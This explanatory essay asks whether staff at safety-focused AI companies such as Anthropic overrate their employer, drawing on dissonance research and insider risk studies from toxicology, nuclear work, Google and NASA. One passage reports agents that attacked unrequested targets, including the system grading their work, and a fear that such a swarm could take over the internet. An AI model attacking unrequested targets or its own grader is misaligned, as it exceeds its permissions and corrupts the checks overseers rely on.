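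Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point even if no other company does, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

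Another objection is to choosing a job by estimating its effects on the world at all. Saunders, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, warns that such estimates leave out the ways a person's picture of the world may be wrong or their thinking corrupted. He says people had plausible arguments of this kind for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the bomb on Japan. The 15% example has the same problem, since changing one uncertain number by a few points reverses the answer. But the decision to stay away also rests on uncertain numbers. Someone who distrusts such estimates could do what Carlsmith did and announce in advance that they will leave if they find they were wrong.

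### Can every company be the responsible one?

Staff at several rival companies may each believe that their own company would use powerful AI best. At most one of these groups can be right, but many could be right that their company makes the world safer.

In a hypothetical industry, five companies are equally likely to build the decisive system, with true risks of catastrophe of 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 18%. If the 9% company closed and the others shared its chances equally, the total risk would rise from 12% to 12.75%. Closing the 6% company would also raise the risk, closing the 12% company would leave it unchanged, and closing either of the other two would lower it. So if staff at all five believe they are making the world safer, those at three companies are wrong.

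The result depends on who takes over. Karnofsky thinks people who want to win and worry less would fill the gap. If the 18% company, the most reckless of the five, always inherited a departing rival's chances of winning, staff at the other four would all be right that the world is safer with their company in the race. Only the 18% company's staff would be wrong to believe this about their own company, even though the same belief at all five would look like a collective delusion.

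People also disagree about what using power well means. Carlsmith expected to give misaligned AI more weight, relative to threats such as AI-powered authoritarianism, than many of his new colleagues would. An engineer who most fears a dictatorship and one who most fears losing control of AI could reasonably prefer different companies, even if they agreed on all the facts about those companies.

It isn't clear how many staff outside Anthropic hold this opinion of their employer. If most do, an outsider can't use their confidence to judge which company deserves it. Accounts from people who have worked at more than one company, such as Coxon and Wu, are more useful, as are outside tests applied in the same way to every company.

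### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei tried to answer the charge that Anthropic speeds up the AI race. He said that two things had persuaded him that the industry must slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development dramatically since roughly that summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

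He proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

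The November essay added an outline for legislation, including required risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. It also described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

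Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because the company gave something up. But a company that slows down alone can undo much of the benefit. In the invented example, suppose extra care cuts the company's own risk from 10% to 9% but also cuts its chance of building the decisive system from 25% to 20%. Leaving aside any effect on the race, the total risk moves from 13.75% to 13.8%, so the care achieves nothing. If the same care cut every developer's risk by a tenth and left their chances of building the decisive system unchanged, the total risk would fall to about 12.4%.

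That is a good argument for rules that bind everyone. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that Amodei should set the pace, since Anthropic is winning. A limit agreed while Anthropic leads might help it stay ahead. That is a reason for governments and outsiders to write the rules and check compliance, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Amodei still says that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. But on 4 June, Axios reported that Anthropic had become the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants the means to pause in an emergency but doesn't want a pause now. Carlsmith goes further and would like the world to stop building superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

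The 14-day wait could become a small test of the argument that draws many worried people to Anthropic. If the race to the top works as Amodei describes, candidates will mention the wait to other companies, and some of those companies will adopt their own.

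## Would cognitive dissonance make staff optimistic about their own company?

Carlsmith expected that working at Anthropic might change his beliefs. The best-known theory of how a job can do that comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Festinger argued that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, or when a belief conflicts with something they have done, and that they try to relieve it. Actions are hard to undo, so people often change the belief instead. A smoker who knows that smoking kills can quit, but can also decide that the evidence is exaggerated or that smoking is worth the risk because it calms the nerves.

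The encyclopedia article *Cognitive dissonance* describes a 2012 survey that followed smokers in four countries. Those who quit dropped many of their justifications for smoking, but took them up again if they relapsed. Justifications about the benefits of smoking came back more strongly than those that played down its dangers. The survey can't prove that quitting changed anyone's beliefs, since people may also quit because they stop believing their justifications. But if AI company staff resemble these smokers, an uneasy employee is more likely to form a better opinion of the company than to play down the danger.

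### Two classic experiments

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and James Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith at Anthropic) had male students at Stanford spend an hour on very dull tasks. Each student filled and emptied a tray of spools for half an hour, then turned 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time for the rest. The experimenter asked some of them to tell the next participant, who was an accomplice, that the tasks had been enjoyable. He paid half of these students $1 and the other half $20.

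An interviewer later asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The 20 students paid $20 to lie gave an average rating of −0.05, close to the −0.45 from 20 students who hadn't been asked to lie. The 20 students paid only $1 gave an average of +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students paid $1 had no such excuse and came to believe what they had said. Psychologists call this experimental design "induced compliance."

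Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills published the other classic experiment the same year, a test of effort justification. They recruited 63 women students for a discussion group about sex. Before joining, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, some read milder words, and the rest had no test. All of them then listened to what they thought was the group talking, but was a deliberately dull recording about animal mating behaviour. The women who took the embarrassing test gave the discussion an average score of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none. According to an Atlantic article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, people who had gone through a lot to get in looked for whatever was good about the group, while the others could easily see how boring it was.

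Both designs have parallels at an AI company. An employee who writes a public defence of the company's strategy is in a similar position to the students who praised the spools. Someone who gave up an academic career and sat through months of interviews has sacrificed a lot to join.

### Does an AI job create dissonance?

Later psychologists decided that inconsistency alone was not enough to change people's beliefs. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that people change their beliefs when they feel responsible for a harmful result. In their view, this requires that people acted freely and could have foreseen the result. The $20 payment suggests that people must also have no good outside excuse for what they did.

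Staff at safety-focused companies mostly act freely and can foresee the harm, since good AI researchers have other offers and Anthropic warns investors of existential risks. The condition about excuses is harder to judge. An average shareholding of nearly $44 million seems to provide the same kind of excuse as the $20 payment, but a far larger one. If Festinger was right, engineers who can tell themselves that they took the job for the money have less need to believe that it helps humanity. In *Crime and Punishment Again*, Dickens (1986) used similar reasoning to conclude that harsher punishment could increase crime. People under a mild threat have to find their own reasons to obey the law, which a severe threat makes unnecessary.

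Cognitive dissonance theory predicts more belief change among people who joined Anthropic in 2021 for shares in a risky start-up than among its highly paid recent recruits. Self-selection would produce the same pattern, because early recruits probably believed in the mission more to begin with. People who think of themselves as working for the good of the world may also be uncomfortable justifying their jobs by the pay.

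Dissonance also requires a conflict. Ana, the invented engineer from earlier, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% and thinks it would be 16% without her employer. Her fear of AI is consistent with her choice of job, so she has nothing to explain away. The conflict begins only if she comes to doubt the company. Dissonance is therefore a poor explanation of why worried people join, but it could explain why they are slow to accept bad news about their employer afterwards.

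### Four ways to relieve the conflict

Suppose Ana learns that her employer's latest release led two rivals to cut their safety testing short. She starts to suspect that the risk would be 14% without her employer, which would mean her work makes the world more dangerous. The table shows four ways she could relieve the discomfort.

| What Ana changes | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Her general risk estimate | It falls from 15% to 2% | Any harm her employer does must be small |
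| Her comparative estimate | She decides the risk would be 17% without her employer | Her work makes the world safer after all |
| Her own-model estimate | It falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The model she works on can't be part of the problem |
| Her job | She resigns | She no longer contributes |

Changing her comparative estimate is the easiest way for her to reduce the dissonance, because nobody can observe the world in which her employer doesn't exist. Leaving may mean losing unvested shares, friends and a career. Lowering her general estimate would put her at odds with colleagues who talk about the danger every day. Test results and outside reviewers somewhat limit how far she can lower her own-model estimate. If dissonance affects staff at safety-focused companies, it should therefore affect their comparative estimates most. Even a small change can matter. In the 15% example,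 lowering one guess about the company from 10% to 6% was enough to make joining look right.

At a company with no safety mission, employees might first lower their estimate of the danger from AI in general. Worry about AI is less a part of the culture there, and employees can't easily justify their work by pointing to the danger.

A high general estimate can even make the mission more attractive, because cutting a large risk by a given fraction does more good than cutting a small one by the same fraction, as in the six-candidate example. Becoming less afraid of AI would remove much of Ana's reason for working at her company. An employee who talks openly about extinction may still be relieving dissonance by overrating the company that is supposed to prevent it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is weak evidence of whether he judges Anthropic too kindly. His remark that the company is "not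 clearly on track" to align superintelligence is better evidence that he doesn't.

People can also reduce dissonance by deciding that the matter is trivial or that they aren't responsible. Researchers told Sun, "If I don't do it, they're going to do it", a belief that would relieve their sense of responsibility without changing their estimate of the risk. Signing an open letter or giving away most of one's shares might do the same, though either may also be an entirely sincere response to the danger.

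### Choosing what to believe about a dangerous job

Economists have used Festinger's idea to model dangerous work. In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), George Akerlof and William Dickens assumed that people care what they believe, have some control over it, and tend to keep a belief once they have it. *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), from the free-market think tank FEE, describes the workers in the model as drawn into hazardous jobs by higher wages.

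In the model, workers know the true danger when they take the job, before any protective equipment exists. Fear is unpleasant, so each worker settles on a belief about the danger somewhere between zero and the truth. When equipment later goes on sale, workers decide whether to buy it based on what they now believe.

Suppose an accident would cost a worker $100,000 and the true chance of one is 2%, so the average loss is $2,000. Equipment that prevents the accident costs $500, so buying it saves $1,500 on average. A worker will buy it only if they believe the chance of an accident is at least 0.5%, since 0.5% of $100,000 is $500. A worker who means to buy has no reason to be more frightened than that, and so settles on a belief of exactly 0.5%. If living with that much fear is less unpleasant than losing $1,500, the worker accepts it and later buys the equipment. Otherwise, the worker believes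 the job is perfectly safe and doesn't buy it.

Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue that safety rules can help even workers who would refuse protection if given the choice. In the same model, the worker who buys the equipment still thinks the danger is a quarter of what it is. A company's staff could likewise take real precautions, and sincerely support them, while believing the risk from their AI models is several times smaller than it is.

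An AI engineer differs from the worker in the model because most of the cost of neglecting protection falls on other people. If too little testing leads to a catastrophe, the engineer is one victim among billions. Self-interest therefore gives the engineer less reason to be realistic, although conscience and professional pride may give more. A miner who leaves the mine is safe, but an engineer who leaves Anthropic is in just as much danger from AI as before, so quitting can relieve the engineer's guilt but not their fear. People outside AI companies share that fear, so they also have a motive to believe that AI is safe.

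The model is more plausible as a description of which reports people read, whom they talk to and when they stop asking questions, since nobody simply decides to believe that an accident has a 0.5% chance. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding that workers in riskier industries perceived more risk. This rules out complete denial by everyone, but workers could still underestimate the danger. If they all believed their jobs were half as dangerous as they really were, they would still rank the industries correctly.

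### When denial spreads

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, a worker settles on a belief on their own. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who share a project and whose choices affect one another. Everyone sees the same warning sign, and each person either acknowledges it, explains it away or forgets it. Acknowledging it leads to better decisions, but the person then has to live with the prospect of a bad outcome.

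Colleagues partly determine how bad that prospect is. If they make the outcome worse by ignoring the warning, the truth becomes more painful and other people are more tempted to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". Realism spreads for the same reason, because colleagues who face the problem make it less frightening to think about.

A team that receives a warning about its new model could settle into either facing it or ignoring it, even with the same people and the same evidence. Suppose each member who faces the warning avoids 3 units of loss but feels dread equal to half the team's total expected loss. If everyone else faces the warning, the expected loss is 4 and the dread is only 2, so facing it is worthwhile. If everyone else ignores it, the expected loss is 10 and the dread is 5, so ignoring it is easier.

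When denial helps the group, people have less reason to deny the facts as more of their colleagues do so. Suppose we swap the two losses, so that colleagues' optimism keeps a useful project going and cuts the expected loss from 10 to 4. Someone surrounded by realists now feels a dread of 5 and ignores the facts, while someone surrounded by optimists feels a dread of only 2 and can face them. The team ends up with both realists and optimists. This is one reason why *Groupthink* distinguishes harmful delusion from group morale, which can leave everyone better off.

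A company that is about to release a dangerous AI model is in the first situation, since each person who ignores the warning makes a disaster more likely. Staff with valuable shares have even more to dread. The theoretical model also implies that realism and delusion spread from leaders to staff, because leaders' decisions affect staff more than staff's decisions affect leaders. Anthropic's leaders talk about extinction in public, which should make it easier for staff to be realistic about AI in general. The leaders would have to be just as frank about the company's own models and strategy for staff to be realistic about those too.

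*Groupthink* also points out that, before anything goes wrong, everyone in an organisation gains from protecting people who bring bad news, but that many of them would rather not hear the news once it arrives. This is a good reason to give outside evaluators access in advance, on terms the company can't easily withdraw.

### How well has the theory held up?

Cognitive dissonance theory recently did badly in its largest laboratory test. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students who argued against their own views wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. An experimenter told some of them to begin and reminded others that they were free to refuse. Another group wrote on a neutral subject. The theory predicts that people who feel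 free to refuse will change their minds more than people who are following instructions.

Students who could refuse did not support the policy more than those who had less choice. Among the 3,822 students left in the main analysis after exclusions, the two groups averaged 2.60 and 2.66, respectively, on a nine-point scale of support. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction. The experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model, published in 1983, had found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations with only ten people in each group.

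Writing the essay did have an effect. Students in the neutral group averaged 2.14, about half a point below the others. Dissonance could still explain this, since Festinger's original idea was inconsistency and the emphasis on choice came later. The essay writers also reported feeling more conflicted than the neutral group. But among those who could refuse, the people who felt most uncomfortable favoured the policy least, which doesn't fit a simple account in which discomfort causes the change.

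The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. People at AI companies spend weeks writing risk reports that argue for a conclusion, and an employee who drafts the case that a model is safe might come to find it more convincing, even if they felt no discomfort and didn't choose the assignment. The effect on the students was small, half a point on a nine-point scale after five minutes of writing, and nobody knows whether months of professional writing would have a larger one. A simple precaution would be to have someone else write the opposing case.

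Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, objected that students in the replication's low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had been presented as support for the theory even though their low-choice groups reported feeling even freer. Other critics reanalysed the replication's data and found that essay writers who felt freer changed their minds more. But Sleegers and colleagues noted that people with strong opinions might both feel less free to argue the other side and be harder to persuade.

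Sleegers and colleagues say they have not disproved the theory, because they tested only one design. Their survey of the older evidence is at least as worrying as the failed replication. In 104 earlier studies of this kind, the median group size was 13.5 people. A study would need about 86 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology. None had that many, and the largest averaged 70 per group. With samples so small, a literature full of successes suggests that many failures went unpublished.

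Evidence for effort justification outside the laboratory is also thin. Cimino and Thomas (2026) write in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* that there is "minimal" rigorous evidence that painful initiations make groups more united. They define hazing as demands that seem excessive or irrelevant to what the group does. Interviews at an AI company mostly test skills the job requires, so studies of hazing are a poor guide to them anyway. Even harsh initiations may partly be training. In *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues surveyed 269 students and found that athletes reported more physical challenge and pain than members of fraternities and sororities, who reported more embarrassment.

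The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* includes studies of military conscription and concludes that forced or effortful participation doesn't lead people to justify it. But the conscription studies are weak evidence against classic dissonance theory, because conscripts had no choice and the theory predicts the most belief change in people who chose to take part.

### The prophecy that failed

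Festinger's most famous evidence came from a small group who believed in flying saucers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue the believers beforehand. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the aliens came, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts much more eagerly.

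In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used the researchers' newly opened notes to show that much of this is false. The group had been seeking converts for months before the date. It broke up afterwards, and Martin soon told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up. The researchers also interfered. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, and one of the paid observers faked messages from aliens.

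Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, told Riecken that night, "I've cut every bridge", and said he couldn't afford to doubt. His words closely fit effort justification, but he may have been speaking partly to comfort a friend, because Riecken had just pretended to be losing his own faith and begged him for help.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that these flaws weaken the idea of dissonance less than Kelly thinks, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly doesn't count this as belief surviving disproof, since only the prediction about the flood had failed. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that staff at AI companies might readily admit that a particular forecast or safety test was wrong while keeping a broader faith in the company that no single event could disprove.

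### What would count against the theory?

When The New Yorker published an article that cast doubt on dissonance theory, Harmon-Jones complained that its author had left out criticisms from two experts, and called this selective avoidance "consistent with dissonance theory predictions". A critic could equally say that psychologists defend the theory because they have spent their careers on it. A theory doesn't help settle an argument if both sides can use it to explain away their opponents' views.

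Someone could easily use dissonance in the same way to explain whatever AI company staff say or do. Staff who say AI is very dangerous could be making their mission seem important, those who say it is safe could be calming their fears, and those who resign could be relieving the conflict another way. Dissonance doesn't explain any of these patterns if it fits all of them, so anyone who blames it should say in advance what would prove them wrong.

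A good time to test for cognitive dissonance is between accepting a job and starting it, when people have committed themselves but have not yet seen the company from the inside. Suppose a company surveyed 200 candidates the day before they answered an offer and again a month later, before anyone had started work. If dissonance is important, those who accepted should already think better of the company than before, and those who declined should think worse of it. If neither group's views change until the new staff have been at work for some time, the likelier cause is what they learn there or the influence of colleagues.

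Another test would be how staff react to bad news. If their company's model failed an important safety test, dissonance would make committed staff raise their estimates of its risk less than equally expert outsiders who saw the same results. If both groups raised their estimates equally, the theory would fail in the case that matters most for safety. If staff raised theirs less, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might know of fixes that outsiders didn't.

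### Motivated reasoning and loyalty

Even if staff judge their employer too kindly, dissonance isn't necessarily the cause. Motivated reasoning can start from any wish, not only the wish to see one's past choices as sensible. An engineer with $10 million in shares may hope that the next model is safe to release simply because a delay would be expensive, without feeling guilty or even having thought about whether the job is right.

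Loyalty doesn't require a conflict either. People who like and admire their colleagues tend to trust their judgement and defend them against outsiders. Loyalty can also keep people quiet about doubts they still have, whereas dissonance removes the doubts.

These explanations predict different things, at least in their simplest forms.

| | Dissonance | Financial motive | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
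| When bias begins | On freely committing to the job | On getting a financial stake | Gradually, as ties to colleagues grow |
| Effect of higher pay | Less bias | More bias | Little direct effect |
| Staff who arrived through a takeover | Little bias | Bias once they hold shares | Bias after some time |
| After leaving | Bias fades or reverses | Bias fades once the shares are sold | Bias fades slowly |

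Pay provides the clearest way to distinguish dissonance from a financial motive. If staff with the most valuable shares judged their company's models most generously, a financial motive would be a better explanation than dissonance. The people with the most valuable shares also joined early, so a fair comparison would need to be among people who joined at about the same time.

The bias could reverse after someone leaves, because resigning is also a sacrifice that a person may want to justify. Someone who gave up a fortune by leaving has a motive to believe that the company was reckless. By this logic, Coxon's judgment of Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny as the judgments of the colleagues who stayed, though the theory gives no reason to assume that either side is wrong.

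Anonymous surveys would help separate loyalty from the other two explanations. Staff who are hiding their doubts out of loyalty should give higher estimates of the risk from their own company's models when nobody can identify them, while anonymity will make no difference to staff who have sincerely convinced themselves that those models are safe.

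## What happened when workers in other hazardous fields judged their own work?

Nobody has run such tests at a safety-focused company, but researchers have compared the judgments of insiders and outsiders in several older industries. Insiders usually saw less danger in their own field than outsiders did. Most of the studies can't show whether insiders arrived with that view or acquired it at work. In a few cases, later events showed which group was right.

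### Toxicologists in industry and universities

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. Some work for chemical companies and others for universities or governments, so researchers can compare how people with similar training but different employers answer the same question. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Industry toxicologists were less than half as likely as the others to agree.

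Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*), where 150 of 490 toxicologists replied, and in Britain a year later (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996), where 312 of 857 replied. In both surveys they also asked, more generally, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is a reliable guide to a human's.

| Survey | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
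|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | Animal reactions predict human ones | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | Animal reactions predict human ones | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| Britain | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

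In Britain, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when the tests found cancer. Motivated reasoning could explain the exception, though agreement that the tests were reliable also fell by 15 points in cancer cases among British government toxicologists, who had no products to defend. Toxicologists also had a scientific reason for doubt, since 85.5% of the British respondents thought animal studies exaggerate the risk because some effects occur only at high doses.

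The gap between industry and university toxicologists on the cancer question was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the British one about one time in six. The three surveys are more convincing together because the gap is in the same direction in all of them.

None of these surveys can separate selection from belief change, because each person answered only once. Toxicologists who are relaxed about chemicals may prefer to work in industry, or industry may make them relaxed. The jobs also differ. In Canada, industry toxicologists did more product testing, while academics spent more time on research. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of the academics but only 22.9% of the industry group, and women rated almost every hazard as more dangerous than men did. The mix of men and women probably doesn't explain the whole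 gap, though. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree with the statement about cancer, that would account for only three points of the ten-point gap.

In the British survey, academics were also much more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in suntanning and alcohol, which few of the industry group's employers would have sold. Loyalty to an employer's products wouldn't explain that difference, but a generally relaxed attitude to risk would. People probably have that attitude before they take the job, which suggests that selection played a part.

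Managers may worry even less. For *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (1998), Mertz, Slovic and Purchase surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company, who saw lower risks than the British toxicologists did. Nineteen people at one company are too few to prove much, but the same thing happened at NASA.

These surveys don't show which group was right, and the experts disagreed widely even when they had the same data. Slovic and colleagues showed the British toxicologists the results of four animal studies of one chemical, and only eight of the 312 matched the official expert panel's verdict on all four. In a shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic called the difference between employers an "affiliation bias" and thought it a natural result of ambiguous science. The evidence about catastrophic risk from AI is more ambiguous than the evidence about most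 chemicals, so it leaves at least as much room for such a bias.

### People who work with radiation

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* reports a survey of 428 employees at one nuclear plant. They thought nuclear plants were safer and a serious accident was less likely than the public did. The employees may have been biased, or the public may have exaggerated the danger. The survey doesn't show which is true, or whether the employees held these views before they took the job.

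Most radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and nuclear waste but more about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012).

Some workers also worry more than outsiders do about the hazards of their own jobs. *Risk perception by industrial radiographers* (2001) compares British and Hungarian radiographers, who use radiation to look for hidden flaws in metal, with 1,461 British citizens. The radiographers rated their risks from radiation considerably higher than the citizens did. The two groups gave similar ratings on average across all the hazards in the survey, so general anxiety doesn't explain the difference. The radiographers probably do face more radiation than most citizens, in which case they were right to worry more.

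The plant employees judged how likely their industry was to cause a disaster, while the radiographers judged a danger to themselves. When staff at an AI company estimate the risk from their own company's models, their task is more like the plant employees', since most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

Perko, Adam and Stassen (2015), in *The differences in perception of radiological risks*, compared members of the public with new employees in the nuclear sector and with experienced staff whose work exposes them to radiation. This design is better suited to separating selection from belief change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public rates the danger of a nuclear accident at 6 out of 10, new employees at 4 and experienced staff at 3. The two-point gap between the public and new employees existed before the job could have changed anyone's mind much, so it must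 come mostly from selection or earlier training. The one-point gap between new and experienced staff could come from belief change, or from attrition if the most worried recruits had left. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to tell which.

### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent a long period among scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described a staff that ranged from conservatives to liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. But they shared the belief that they built nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, because each side's fear of retaliation would prevent war.

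Many of them had instead joined for the physics, the equipment and a secure job away from the competition of university life. They then had to pass a security investigation, learn to keep secrets from their families and work their way up under senior designers. Gusterson compared nuclear tests to rituals that marked a scientist's full membership of the group and strengthened everyone's sense that people could control the weapons.

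This is better evidence of belief change than the surveys, because Gusterson could describe how newcomers came to think like their colleagues. The scientists' mixed politics also make it unlikely that the laboratory simply attracted people from one political camp. But selection still played a role, since people who thought nuclear weapons plainly immoral would rarely have applied. Gusterson also relied partly on scientists' memories of what they believed when they arrived, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. The change might have come from cognitive dissonance or from ordinary persuasion by colleagues who had thought about deterrence for decades.

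Livermore is the closest parallel to a safety-focused AI company, because its weapons scientists also believed that building something dangerous prevents something worse. A designer could know how many people a bomb would kill and still feel confident that it made the world safer. In the same way, an AI researcher can be frank about the risk of extinction and still overrate their employer's strategy.

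The two arguments differ in that a nuclear weapon is supposed to prevent war while it sits unused, whereas companies build AI models for people to use every day. The case for a careful AI company also depends on that company being safer than its rivals, while deterrence doesn't require one side's bombs to be safer than the other's.

Nobody can easily check whether the Livermore scientists were right. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits their view, but it could also be good luck.

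### Betting on projects at Google and Ford

Forecasts about a company's own projects are much easier to check. Google once let employees bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. They used a play currency to trade contracts that paid one unit if an event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.60 implied a 60% chance. Google converted winnings into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed 270 of these markets from 2005 to 2007, along with markets at Ford and a basic materials company.

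In prediction markets, Google's employees priced outcomes that would be good for the company about 10 percentage points too high. The bias was 24 points for project deadlines, which depended on the employees' own work. It was small and statistically unclear for demand for Google's products. For outside news, employees were too pessimistic by about 11 points. An earlier analysis, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), suggests an even larger bias. In markets with two possible outcomes, the average price of the one better for Google was 46%, when a well-calibrated price would have been about 20%.

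Newer employees were more optimistic than those who had been at Google longer. If working there had gradually made people fonder of its projects, one would expect the opposite. The newer employees seem to have arrived optimistic, either because optimists had chosen Google or because they were inexperienced. Google was hiring mostly people straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these recruits may have mistaken the company's goals for forecasts. The analysis compares people hired at different times and doesn't follow each person's views, so it can't show how much of the difference arose because employees became more realistic and how much because optimists left.

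The bias also faded, from about 21 points at the start of the period to nothing by the end, two and a half years later. This may be partly because bad forecasters stopped trading. Only about a third of the people who traded in one quarter traded in the next, and those who had done well were more likely to return. Traders with good records also tended to bet against optimistic prices, while the number of trades a person had made had little clear effect on their optimism. Prices could therefore have become more realistic without many people changing their minds.

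Friends of a project's team bet more optimistically on it than other employees did. The team members themselves seemed to do the same, though they placed too few bets to be sure. Programmers as a group made better bets than other staff. So the most useful forecasts came from people who understood the technology but weren't attached to the project.

Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress their managers, but that can't fully explain their optimism, which rose and fell with Google's share price. After the shares gained 2% in a day, employees briefly priced good outcomes three to four points higher than usual. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to mood. Staff who own shares in an AI company may have similar swings of mood when they judge its models.

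At Ford, employees bet on whether proposed features, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car, would appeal to focus groups. They overpriced the features by about 11 points. Features with only lukewarm support from employees never did well enough with the focus groups. But the markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could score lasted only about two weeks, and some of the bias may have come from a preference for buying contracts over selling them. Ford's sales forecasts had little bias. The third company's markets had no general optimistic bias, but almost all of them were about outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and Google's employees hadn't been too optimistic about such events either.

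Despite their biases, employees often forecast better than the experts in charge. When they predicted demand for Google's products, their average squared error was 27% lower than that of the forecasts implied by product managers. At Ford it was 25% lower than the official sales forecaster's, but with only 78 forecasts this could have been luck. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and each quarter employees had bet heavily that it would fail. An executive then changed the plan and filled the job.

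But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted an employee prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. Employees at these companies were realistic enough to foresee problems, but their leaders didn't want the forecasts to circulate.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' lowest figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years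 and expect to lose only one.

Feynman found similar disagreement about the main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated the engine's risk of failure at about 1/33 of what Marshall's engineers estimated. Bias towards their own company could explain the difference, but they may also have known more about the engine or used a narrower definition of failure.

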